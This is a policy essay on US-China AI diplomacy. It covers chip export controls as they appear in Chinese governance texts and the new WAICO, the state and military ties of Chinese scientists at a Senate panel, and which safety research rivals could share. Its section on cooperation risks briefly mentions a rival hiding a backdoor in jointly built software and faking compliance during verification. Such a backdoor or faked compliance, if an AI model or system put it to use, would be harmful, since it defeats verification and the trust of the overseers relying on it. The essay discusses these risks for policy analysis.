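Chinese officials complained about chip controls in Geneva, and they do the same at the United Nations and at China's own AI conferences, usually in vaguer words. Critics think the vagueness helps them. Beijing asks for AI governance that is inclusive, fair and open to developing countries, and it is hard to defend a ban on selling advanced chips in those terms. A government may endorse the principles to get training for its engineers, then find that it has partly accepted that the American controls are illegitimate. Some commentary on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in July 2026, draws the contrast openly. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents a choice between a Chinese-led approach that includes developing countries and an American one "centred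 on export controls".

### The wording of five texts

China first set out its position in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which it also circulated as a UN General Assembly document. It then proposed a resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, which the General Assembly adopted as *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) is the official summary of Xi's speech to the 2026 conference. The day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through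 the agreement's main articles.

| Text | Words that bear on the controls | Words about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese initiative, 2023 | "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| UN resolution, 2024 | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Action plan, 2025 | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | "build a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" |
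| Xi's speech, 2026 | "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 (as Magliveras gives it) | "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" | "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI" |

The 2023 initiative comes closest to describing the controls. It opposes "unilateral coercive measures", a common diplomatic term for sanctions that a country imposes without the UN Security Council, and "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. Global Times linked the initiative to American policy as soon as it was released. The day before, Washington had tightened its export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment and added Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which means exports to them need a licence. China's Commerce Ministry demanded that the United States drop the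 restrictions immediately. The drafters are very unlikely to have written the whole initiative overnight, but they could have been objecting to the earlier controls, which were already a year old.

The resolution that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 used much milder language. Members noted that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hold AI back, but did not name any. Beijing can argue that this phrase covers the chip controls, and Washington can reply that its controls are lawful. Members also limited the resolution to non-military AI and supported technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves a seller free to refuse. The United States supported the resolution, which had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, praised the American role and attacked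 a Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The resolution does not include that complaint.

The 2025 plan is vaguer than the initiative. It calls for an "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", and the word "non-sensitive" leaves governments room to restrict whatever they consider sensitive, which for Washington includes advanced chips. Just Security, an American law and policy site, noted that the plan does not mention the United States. Premier Li Qiang was more direct when he proposed WAICO at the same conference, naming an insufficient supply of AI chips among the obstacles, according to the news report *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*.

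Xi's speech is the critics' best evidence that Beijing mixes AI governance with chip export controls. His sentence about "overstretching" comes straight after his call to keep AI under human control, in the same point about risk. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security, so it is easier to move from one to the other in Chinese than in English. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the remark as a renewed objection to American policy. The German broadcaster DW quoted it after noting that the United States and the European Union had restricted technology imports from China on security grounds. Xi may therefore have meant bans on Chinese products as well as the chip controls.

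The WAICO agreement, as Magliveras describes it, contains no clause about export controls. Members commit to matching suppliers with buyers, coordinating technical standards and governance rules, and developing open-source AI together, all in the civilian field. They could still use the organisation to oppose the controls. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and if consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, so as few as 14 of the 29 founders could pass a declaration condemning American policy, though it would not bind anyone outside the organisation.

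Critics are right that Beijing uses AI governance to complain about chip export controls, but the texts other governments have signed with it mostly use milder language on the controls than China's own statements do.

The safety clauses are easier to separate from the chip dispute than the critics suggest. In the initiative, China called for risk-based testing and joint action against misuse by terrorists. The action plan added information sharing about threats and emergency responses to them. According to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), the chair of the July conference also called for stronger safeguards on frontier models. A government could do all of this while every American chip control stayed in force.

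The clauses on "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills and infrastructure, are harder to classify. A poor country that asks for computing power may have no dispute with the United States, but its request still strengthens China's argument that nobody should restrict the supply.

### Whether the campaign has moved anyone

The campaign would have succeeded if the forums had led Washington to relax the controls or other countries to stop cooperating with them. Washington has relaxed the controls, but the known reasons are unrelated to the forums. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed that decision. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had met Trump days earlier, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Li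 proposed WAICO later in July, after the reversal.

Nvidia had opposed the controls from the start, so its lobbying alone cannot explain why they loosened in 2025. By then the White House was more receptive, and Beijing had gained bargaining power by restricting exports of rare earths that American factories needed. The lobbying and the trade pressure probably worked together, since a president who wants a trade deal is easier to persuade that selling chips to China does little harm.

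The larger concession was to allow sales of the H200 to China, though more advanced designs such as the B30A remained unavailable there, according to the news site Domino Theory. Supporters of such sales hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Beijing wants to end that dependence, so its diplomats are unlikely to have been the source of that argument.

The United States also relaxed its chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after the country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline that ran alongside MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Emirates had not joined WAICO by August.

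The forums have not prevented new restrictions. The United States tightened its chip export controls five months after the 2024 resolution, and again in November 2026, four months after the signing in Shanghai.

The evidence on other countries is more mixed. WAICO grew from 29 signatories to 37 within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. But signing did not always mean choosing a side. Tanner and colleagues report that Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, gained ten partners in June 2026, including the European Union and the Netherlands, whose companies make some of the most important chipmaking machines.

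Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica too, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Thailand's prime minister spoke at Xi's conference, but Thailand was not among the 37 in August. In September, China took part in a G20 ministers' statement that endorsed intellectual property and "pro-innovation" policy. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the beginning of Trump's answer to WAICO.

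Many governments had their own reasons to like what China offered. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 of those countries, but he did not promise chips, which China itself lacks.

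Few of the signatories could weaken the controls, because most make neither advanced chips nor the machines for producing them. Countries such as Malaysia matter more, because Chinese companies can rent American chips in their data centres. Washington needs these governments to help police shipments and rentals, and a refusal would be evidence that the campaign was working. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports no such refusal.

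### The threat to American companies' markets

Beijing's diplomacy could also hurt the United States commercially, even if the export controls stay in place. Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Ryan Fedasiuk make this case in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026). They argue that a country that writes technical standards can more easily keep its technological lead, and that its companies keep an edge abroad. They expect that as regulators in developing countries adopt Beijing's approach, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices. Cheap Chinese open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards even while the United States leads at the frontier.

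The mechanism is plausible, and WAICO's members have agreed to align their technical standards, but SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead them to adopt Chinese-led standards. Price may matter more than diplomacy. DW reports that Chinese models are winning users around the world because they cost less, and a country that already runs on them may adopt Chinese standards for convenience. American policy can also drive customers away. Tanner and colleagues cite an article by one of them, Cameron Kerry, arguing that the administration damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI by embargoing Anthropic's latest models.

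Wong and Fedasiuk also count Senator Sanders's April panel as part of the offensive, because the two Chinese experts on it praised their country's safety work. That is a reason to be careful about public platforms, but a weaker objection to officials comparing tests in private, which gives Beijing no new customers. If the danger is that China writes the rules while Washington avoids multilateral meetings, one remedy is for Washington to attend more of them.

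### Chips for safety

Some people who favour talks would also offer Beijing looser chip export controls in return for safety commitments. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, has made the best-known case for considering this. He supported the controls in January 2023, when he thought they might keep frontier AI out of China's hands. By 2026 he had decided they had failed, because Chinese laboratories were only about six months behind.

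A book tour of four Chinese cities also changed Mallaby's view of Chinese attitudes toward AI safety. He told The Wire China that he had about 30 conversations about AI over eight days, and that people brought up safety without his asking. His Chinese translator warned him that only an elite shared this concern and that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. Mallaby accepts that his sample was limited, and claims only that officials in Washington are wrong to be certain that China does not care about safety.

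Mallaby distinguishes the danger posed by China from the danger posed by criminals and terrorists. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow deterred each other but also worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and he wants Washington and Beijing to do the same with AI. Because he fears that a Chinese company will release the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos, he wants both governments to review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and to stop companies publishing the weights of the most powerful ones. He would not give up chip export controls unilaterally, but if Beijing insisted on looser controls in return for such a deal, he thinks that would be "a trade worth considering".

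Singer, writing for Carnegie, which takes no institutional position, says Washington should reject any such trade in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also rejects a grand bargain to end AI competition, and thinks the two governments have enough reason to discuss extreme risks without one. The September session partly supports him, since the Chinese side attended while most of the controls were still in force. But Mallaby wants restrictions on open models, and Beijing may demand larger concessions for those than for a meeting.

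The strongest reason to refuse to trade chips for safety promises is that Washington cannot take back chips that Chinese companies have installed, while Beijing can drop a promise whenever it likes. Making the trade would also support McGuire's view of why Beijing comes to such talks. More chips would help Chinese companies catch up, and Anthropic argues that a closer race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner, with less testing.

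Mallaby also thinks Beijing will probably restrict a Mythos-like model at home to protect its own networks, which makes it less clear why negotiations are needed. When his interviewer raised this, Mallaby answered that China might ban such a model at home but let companies export open versions that would disrupt Western networks. If so, Washington would be negotiating only for limits on exports that mainly threaten countries other than China.

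Such restraint would be unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model's weights. Inspectors would still struggle to tell whether Chinese officials had reviewed a model properly. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told Mallaby that negotiators would also find it hard to define what to ban, because a nuclear weapon is recognisable but the same AI model can serve good and bad purposes.

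Whether the controls have failed depends on what Washington expected of them. They did not keep China from building powerful models, but even Mallaby says they slow China "a bit", and nobody can know how far it would have got with unlimited chips. McGuire expects the controls to matter more as training takes more computing power. The Trump administration has also weakened them, so China's recent progress is a poor test of what strict controls could do.

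The H200 sales also complicate Mallaby's proposal. Washington approved them without asking for a safety commitment, and so gave up part of what he would have traded for one. The November restrictions may have restored some of that leverage. The industry analyst Paul Triolo sees a drawback to using it. He complains that Anthropic does not explain how safety talks would survive the diplomatic effects of tighter controls, and he expects that publicly casting Chinese progress as illicit will make technical dialogue harder.

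### An open grievance and a sincere fear

Beijing openly opposes the controls. The Commerce Ministry denounces them publicly, and Xi's audience in Shanghai understood that he was referring to them. Critics who find the same grievance in a governance document have not shown that its safety language is false. Anthropic supports chip controls that would weaken its competitors and also worries about catastrophic misuse. Nobody can infer from its commercial interest that the worry is fake, and the same caution should apply to China.

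A better way to judge a clause is to ask whether China would still want it if the United States lifted every control. Beijing would still have reason to keep AI under human control and away from terrorists, and to test risky models more strictly, because these measures protect the Party's rule. The complaint about coercive measures would lose its purpose. Most of the safety language passes this test, but that is not evidence that Chinese companies will follow the rules.

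Linking safety talks to chips is a more serious problem than insincerity. If Chinese officials did make the Geneva safety talks conditional on chips, they were using a real danger as leverage. American negotiators can refuse the link, still discuss the danger, and keep complaints about chips out of any joint text. China accepted such an omission in 2024, when its own UN resolution left out the phrase about coercive measures.

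## State and military ties of the Chinese participants

Critics who distrust Beijing's wording on AI safety also distrust the Chinese scientists who discuss it with Americans, because most of those scientists work for state institutions. This criticism became prominent when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. Two Chinese academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video from China. They spoke with Sanders, Max Tegmark and David Krueger for about 75 minutes in a public livestream, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

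### What the critics and the panellists said

Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said on Fox Business that Sanders was a threat to national security, according to *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat*, a Particle News digest of press reports. Nobody had publicly identified an intelligence breach. A week before the panel, in the committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), Crawford and a colleague had accused China of trying to win through "smuggling, distillation, and remote access of U.S. technology", none of which requires a public video call.

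Other critics objected to the guests' employers. Representative Pat Harrigan said that Tsinghua had "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", Fox News (2026) reported. Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group partly funded by Marc Andreessen's firm, wrote that Sanders had given a platform to "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations", according to NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* reported that Andreessen himself called the Chinese involvement "concerning". Senator Dave McCormick objected because of China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft, according to Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*. The critics treated the two men's employers, their advisory posts and Chinese spying as one problem, though each would cause a different kind of harm.

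Xue and Zeng spoke mostly in general terms. Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical method for doing so, and that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a call to stop its development. He described a benchmark from his institute that sorts AI safety threats into 94 classes, and traced them all to human behaviour in the training data. He doubted that anyone could build a perfectly safe AI. Stoll presented him as an advocate of scaling AI back, but Zeng told the panel he was not against powerful AI as such.

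Xue kept closer to Beijing's official positions. He called the US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and described China's step-by-step regulation as balanced, while admitting it had weaknesses. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones obtain AI, a regular theme of Chinese diplomacy. Neither he nor Zeng mentioned chip controls or American data centres, according to the transcript in Pekingnology.

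After the event, staff at Xue's Tsinghua institute, the Institute for AI International Governance, wrote in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) that he had proposed mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk. Neither proposal is in his transcribed remarks. They also celebrated "a rare alignment between Chinese and American scholars". This gives some support to the legitimacy argument, since a Chinese state university used a US senator's event for publicity.

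Sanders replied to his critics by comparing his panel with Trump's meeting with Xi. He said competition with China "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on safety, Semafor reported. The day after the panel, he wrote that he could not understand how anyone ignored the warnings of leading scientists, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). These replies did not address the complaint about his guests' ties, although he had introduced both men by their government committee posts. On 11 May, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists "share technical information" and draw up red lines. The scientists' ties matter far more for that proposal than for a public panel.

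### Five kinds of tie

Some ties to the Chinese state are nearly universal among the country's scientists, and others are rare. From weak to strong, they are:

- state funding of the scientist's employer;
- a seat on a committee that advises the government;
- an employer that also does defence research, in which the scientist may have no part;
- an employer on the US Commerce Department's Entity List;
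- personal work for the armed forces or the intelligence services.

The ranking reflects how easily someone could obtain a scientist's knowledge to misuse it, but it is imperfect. Only the advisory seat and the personal work are the scientist's own ties. The others belong to the institution, so a professor of public policy can rank high because of an engineering laboratory at the same university. The Entity List reflects American decisions as well as Chinese conduct, and the Commerce Department may not have listed every institution that does military work.

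### The participants

Journalists have made the ties harder to judge by getting names and posts wrong. Chinese family names come first, so the family names of the panellists Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are Xue and Zeng. Fox News called them "Lan" and "Yi", and at one point attributed Zeng's comments on his role in policymaking to "Li". Broadband Breakfast credited Xue with briefing the UN Security Council, probably confusing him with Zeng, who told the panel he had briefed it. Responsible Statecraft called Xue an AI professor, but he studies science and technology policy.

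A Townhall (2026) column called the pair "top Chinese AI officials". Both are academics who sit on a national AI governance committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. Xue has chaired the committee and is also an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The word "official" better describes Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a Tsinghua centre that holds security dialogues with American think tanks. She was not on the panel.

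Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large state body with many institutes. He also directs the Beijing institute, which acts as a safety institute for the city. In September 2025 the Commerce Department put another part of the academy, its National Time Service Center, on the Entity List for supporting military space activities and quantum technology, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). Zeng's research is unrelated to those grounds. If the whole academy counts as his employer, then his employer does defence research, but the notice is not evidence that he does any.

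Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who helps convene the IDAIS meetings, leads Tsinghua's College of AI. Xi sent him a public letter of praise, which may give him influence but does not make him an adviser. In 2024 Yao told a Shanghai audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI or by people who misuse it. Ya-Qin Zhang, another IDAIS signatory at Tsinghua, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. He is easily confused with HongJiang Zhang, who signed the same statement but is at the Beijing Academy of AI, which is on the Entity List.

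Tsinghua is a state university, and Singer and colleagues note that presidents of Chinese universities are generally Party officials. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker* (2019) rates it "very high risk", partly because it does so much defence research. In 2018 a Tsinghua vice president, You Zheng, wrote about the university's plans for a laboratory on military uses of AI. Stoll also links Tsinghua to the scanning of Alaskan computer networks that year, during Alaska's trade talks with China. The security company Recorded Future had traced the scans to a Tsinghua internet address, which is evidence that they came from the university's network, but many thousands of people use that network.

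The Shanghai AI Laboratory is also state-backed. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, summarises the laboratory's work on AI tests, including one that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The summary includes no defence research, but IAPS was looking for safety partners, not military links. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that runs safety meetings and publishes research, had a member on the writing team of Bengio's report. There is no public evidence that it has any of the five ties, but like every organisation in China it operates under the Party's authority.

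| Participant | Strongest tie with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Defence research at his employer, Tsinghua |
| Andrew Yao | Defence research at his employer, Tsinghua |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Defence research at his employer, Tsinghua |
| Zeng Yi | Advisory seat (defence research, if the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences counts) |
| Tsinghua University | Defence research |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Entity List |
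| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State funding |
| Concordia AI | None |

No evidence has emerged that any of the four scientists has personally worked for the armed forces or the intelligence services. Such work is often secret, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for work done openly.

The China Center for Information Industry Development has the clearest military link in China's AI safety network, though few critics mention it. It is one of eight members of the association that China launched in Paris as its counterpart to Western safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it also serves the military industry, including by helping to develop military-civilian innovation products. Its membership surprised them because it had played little part in international AI policy.

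### The Beijing Academy of AI's listing

The Beijing Academy of AI builds advanced models and has been closely involved in IDAIS. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the association it belongs to launched in Paris. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the department accused the academy and a company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization". It said they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes.

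The department accused the academy and the company jointly, without saying which built the models and which built the chips. Only the academy has a public record in large models, so the chips may have been the company's work. The notice lists both at addresses on the same floor of a Beijing building, and the department may have regarded them as closely connected.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on listings by majority vote. To list an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The Commerce Department alleged actual defence work by the academy, but published no evidence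 for it.

The academy protested that it was a "private non-profit scientific research institution" (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*) and called the decision a "mistake" (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*). It also cited its published research and its part in international safety dialogues, according to the state newspaper China Daily (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). These are weak answers, because an army can use published models, and an institution can do defence research while its leaders worry sincerely about AI. The academy's claim to be private also fits badly with its government backing.

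Outsiders therefore cannot determine whether the charge was justified. Officials who had seen the intelligence thought it was, which is evidence in its favor. But the United States was also trying to hold back China's AI industry, which gave those officials another reason to list one of its leading laboratories.

In January 2025 the department also listed Zhipu AI, another participant in safety work, and several related companies for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, according to the notice in the Federal Register. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that Zhipu had signed the Seoul safety pledges eight months earlier. Signing a safety pledge therefore appears to be poor evidence that a company stays out of military work.

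American companies need a licence to send the academy any item covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse one. The restriction also covers some goods made abroad. It does not forbid conversation, and the rules exempt published research, so an American scientist can discuss a public paper with someone from the academy but may need a licence to send unpublished software or technical data. The Wire China reported that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. That is plausible because cautious universities may avoid the academy altogether, even where the law allows contact.

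### Military-civil fusion and the intelligence law

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian institutions and its armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s, and since 2017 he has chaired a Party commission that oversees it. The government promotes it through funding, shared laboratories and defence contracts, but does not require every scientist to take part. The US Commerce Department has cited support for the policy as a reason for adding Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including in the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), but it did not use the term in its reasons for listing the Beijing Academy of AI.

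Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argued that American officials often misunderstand military-civil fusion and exaggerate how far China has carried it out. The policy was meant partly to remove barriers between civilian and defence institutions. If Kania and Laskai are right, the policy's existence is weak evidence that any particular laboratory has military ties, and critics need evidence such as the contracts and joint projects that connect Tsinghua with the armed forces.

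Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask them for help, and another article requires the agencies to respect people's rights.

Scholars disagree about how much difference the National Intelligence Law made. Murray Scot Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, warned that the law moved from defence to offence, because citizens and companies could now have a duty to help the agencies collect intelligence. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School (2024), in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*, thinks that foreigners give Article 7 too much weight. Beijing has other ways to put pressure on people.

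Daum corrects a common misreading of the law, but this is little reassurance to someone deciding what to tell a Chinese colleague. The Party leads the courts, so a professor would have little hope of challenging a request from the security services. An American would need to take the same precautions whether the pressure came from a statute or a phone call.

### From ties to harm

Critics usually infer from a scientist's state or military ties that meeting the scientist is harmful. This inference is weakest for the most common ties, because a tie is evidence of bad intentions only if people with bad intentions are more likely to have it. Almost every leading Chinese AI scientist works for an institution that the state funds or supervises, whether or not they would pass information to the security services. Learning that Xue works at Tsinghua therefore hardly changes the odds that Xue would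 do so.

Defence research at a participant's employer is a somewhat better way to distinguish Chinese participants from American ones, but it is common in the United States as well. MIT, where Tegmark works, runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department, but people do not generally treat him as a representative of the Pentagon.

The comparison with MIT has limits, because an American professor can refuse a request from the intelligence agencies, criticise them in public and go to court. A critic can therefore accept that Xue and Zeng are sincere and still worry about who might question them after a meeting. This argument is better than the one about employers, but it applies equally to a Concordia AI researcher with none of the five ties. It is a reason to limit what Americans disclose to anyone in China, but it doesn't help an organiser choose between Chinese guests.

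Defenders of engagement value some of the same ties. Singer and colleagues explain that policy ideas often reach Chinese leaders mainly through academics. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, Xue's committee published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. Experts such as Xue, Yao and Fu later helped create the association launched in Paris. A scientist with no links to officials might speak more freely but would be less likely to change government policy.

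Influence can also run the other way. Singer and colleagues think the government supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions, and note that the association does not appear set up to test Chinese models. An adviser who wants to keep his access also has a reason to describe his country's policies favorably, as Xue did at the Capitol. Americans should therefore give more weight to such an adviser's account of officials' thinking than to his praise of their actions.

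The newsletter NonZero compares Leamer's attacks with McCarthyism, though it concedes that Leamer has not tried to get anybody fired. It warns that the insinuations will make it harder for people of Chinese ancestry in the American technology industry to speak openly about AI. That concern is reasonable. NonZero also calls such accusations groundless, but the remark about Party control has a basis, since Tsinghua is a state university under Party leadership. The suggestion that Sanders served Beijing by talking to a Tsinghua professor is unsupported.

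### Which ties should rule out which activities

Organisers of a public event mainly need to tell the audience who the speakers are. Anyone, including Chinese intelligence officers, could watch the Sanders panel, so the panellists could not have given them anything secret. The remaining risk was that viewers would mistake an adviser to the Chinese government for an independent scholar. Sanders reduced that risk by naming the committee, though a fuller introduction would also have mentioned Xue's work for the State Council.

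In private talks about policy or published research, an advisory seat is a reason to invite someone. Defence research elsewhere in a participant's university should not disqualify them either, as long as the Americans bring nothing they would be unwilling to publish. Americans should be equally cautious with every Chinese participant about sharing unpublished details, such as methods for getting dangerous information out of a model, because the security services can pressure anyone to cooperate.

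Defence research and Entity List status should count for much more in joint projects, where a participant's employer could gain equipment, software or skills. An American laboratory that gave the Beijing Academy of AI access to its computers would be helping an institution that the US government accuses of military work, however harmless the project. Comparing published test results with the academy's scientists would carry little risk.

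A person's own work for the military or intelligence services should normally exclude them from technical exchanges on AI safety. Talks about military AI are an exception, since officials can hardly discuss human control of weapons without the people who would use them.

A ban on all contact with Entity List institutions would be too broad. It would prevent American officials from dealing with China's counterpart to their own testing centre, because that counterpart includes the Beijing Academy of AI, which is on the list. IAPS suggested matching Chinese partners to tasks, such as the telecoms ministry's think tank for model evaluations and Xue's institute for international cooperation. It also recommended the academy for international cooperation, but before the academy was listed. There is a precedent for treating people separately from their institutions. China was not among the first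 members of the network of safety institutes that met in San Francisco in 2024, but individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings, according to DigiChina.

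## What each side can learn from a safety exchange

Americans who limit what they disclose to Chinese colleagues need to know which subjects could give something away. Critics tend to speak of leaks in general, and defenders often reply, just as generally, that safety knowledge is harmless. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more useful because Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examine research subjects separately. They describe four risks for a country that does technical safety work with a rival:

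- the work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways;
- it may improve the rival's AI more than the country's own;
- the country may have to reveal other sensitive information, such as how its digital infrastructure works;
- a hostile participant may abuse the access it gets, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

Hawks mostly worry that sharing safety research will help the rival or reveal secrets. An exchange could also advance both sides' AI capabilities, because safety and capability overlap. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it better behaved but also more useful. A country that wants to keep such improvements to itself may object to sharing them even if both sides gain equally.

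### Which subjects are safer

Bucknall and colleagues then considered the four risks in four research areas where cooperation has been proposed. They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against the harder two.

| Area | Why cooperation may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors mostly confirm what the other side has already declared | Inspectors notice other secrets; a rival plants a backdoor and fakes compliance |
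| Protocols: agreed procedures and good practice | Participants write down what both sides already know, without touching each other's systems | Governments bend the standards to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure: shared software or computing power | Partners use the same system, so one of them can hardly gain a hidden lead | A rival uses general-purpose tools or chips for other work, or tampers with them |
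| Evaluations: tests of models' abilities and behaviour | A test does not in itself improve a model | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or give a rival access to one |

Researchers could develop verification tools in public and pay outsiders to find faults, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. On protocols, Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese companies and officials have used international standards to their own advantage, but call this the exception. They also suggest that governments agree on what counts as an AI incident, a definition negotiators would need for the channel that Trump and Xi announced in September.

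These verdicts are expert judgements, not measurements, and the paper covers the risks of cooperation without weighing the benefits. Several of its 22 authors, including Bengio and Singer, are prominent supporters of engagement, but their ranking still gives the hawks a good argument about the official dialogue. Bessent expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing models before release. Such testing is a form of evaluation, one of the two areas the paper rates as harder. The former negotiators whom Kimmel polled also favoured subjects such as keeping AI from helping weapon-makers. Detailed tests are therefore often hardest to share for the dangers that best justify talks.

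### A compliance check and a biological test

Suppose American and Chinese officials agreed that companies must declare any training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, inspectors would need a way to measure how much computing the chips in a data centre had done. Scientists from both countries could develop the method together, and understanding it would not teach anyone how to build a better model. Inspectors using it would need to report only whether the declared figure was true, a yes-or-no answer that carries at most one bit of information.

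The inspectors are the weak point, since they may notice what chips the company uses or how it guards them. The Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed planes over one another's territory, raised a similar problem. It allowed only certified sensors of a set resolution, and the host country could examine the plane before the flight. These limits reduced the risk, but when the United States left the treaty in 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using the images to help it target critical infrastructure.

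It could be dangerous for the two governments to share detailed tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Useful test questions focus on the steps where an untrained person would fail, so the answers could help the people the tests are meant to stop. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could also use the scores to measure progress.

Testers would also have to explain how they get the best performance out of a model, because a weak test would miss dangerous abilities. One simple method, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their reasoning models. A Chinese company that learned a newer method of this kind could use it commercially.

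The Chinese government employs many expert biologists, so it would probably learn little about pathogens from the questions. The questions would be more dangerous if they spread to people without that expertise. But the methods for getting better performance out of a model would help Chinese developers immediately.

The two governments could avoid most of these problems by telling each other which dangers they test for, who runs the tests and what result would stop a release, while keeping the questions and methods secret. But neither could then check how good the other's tests were, so each would have to take the other's word about the gravest dangers. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure testing systems that keep the test data private. If these work at scale, one country might test another's model without revealing the questions.

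### How Washington shared nuclear locks

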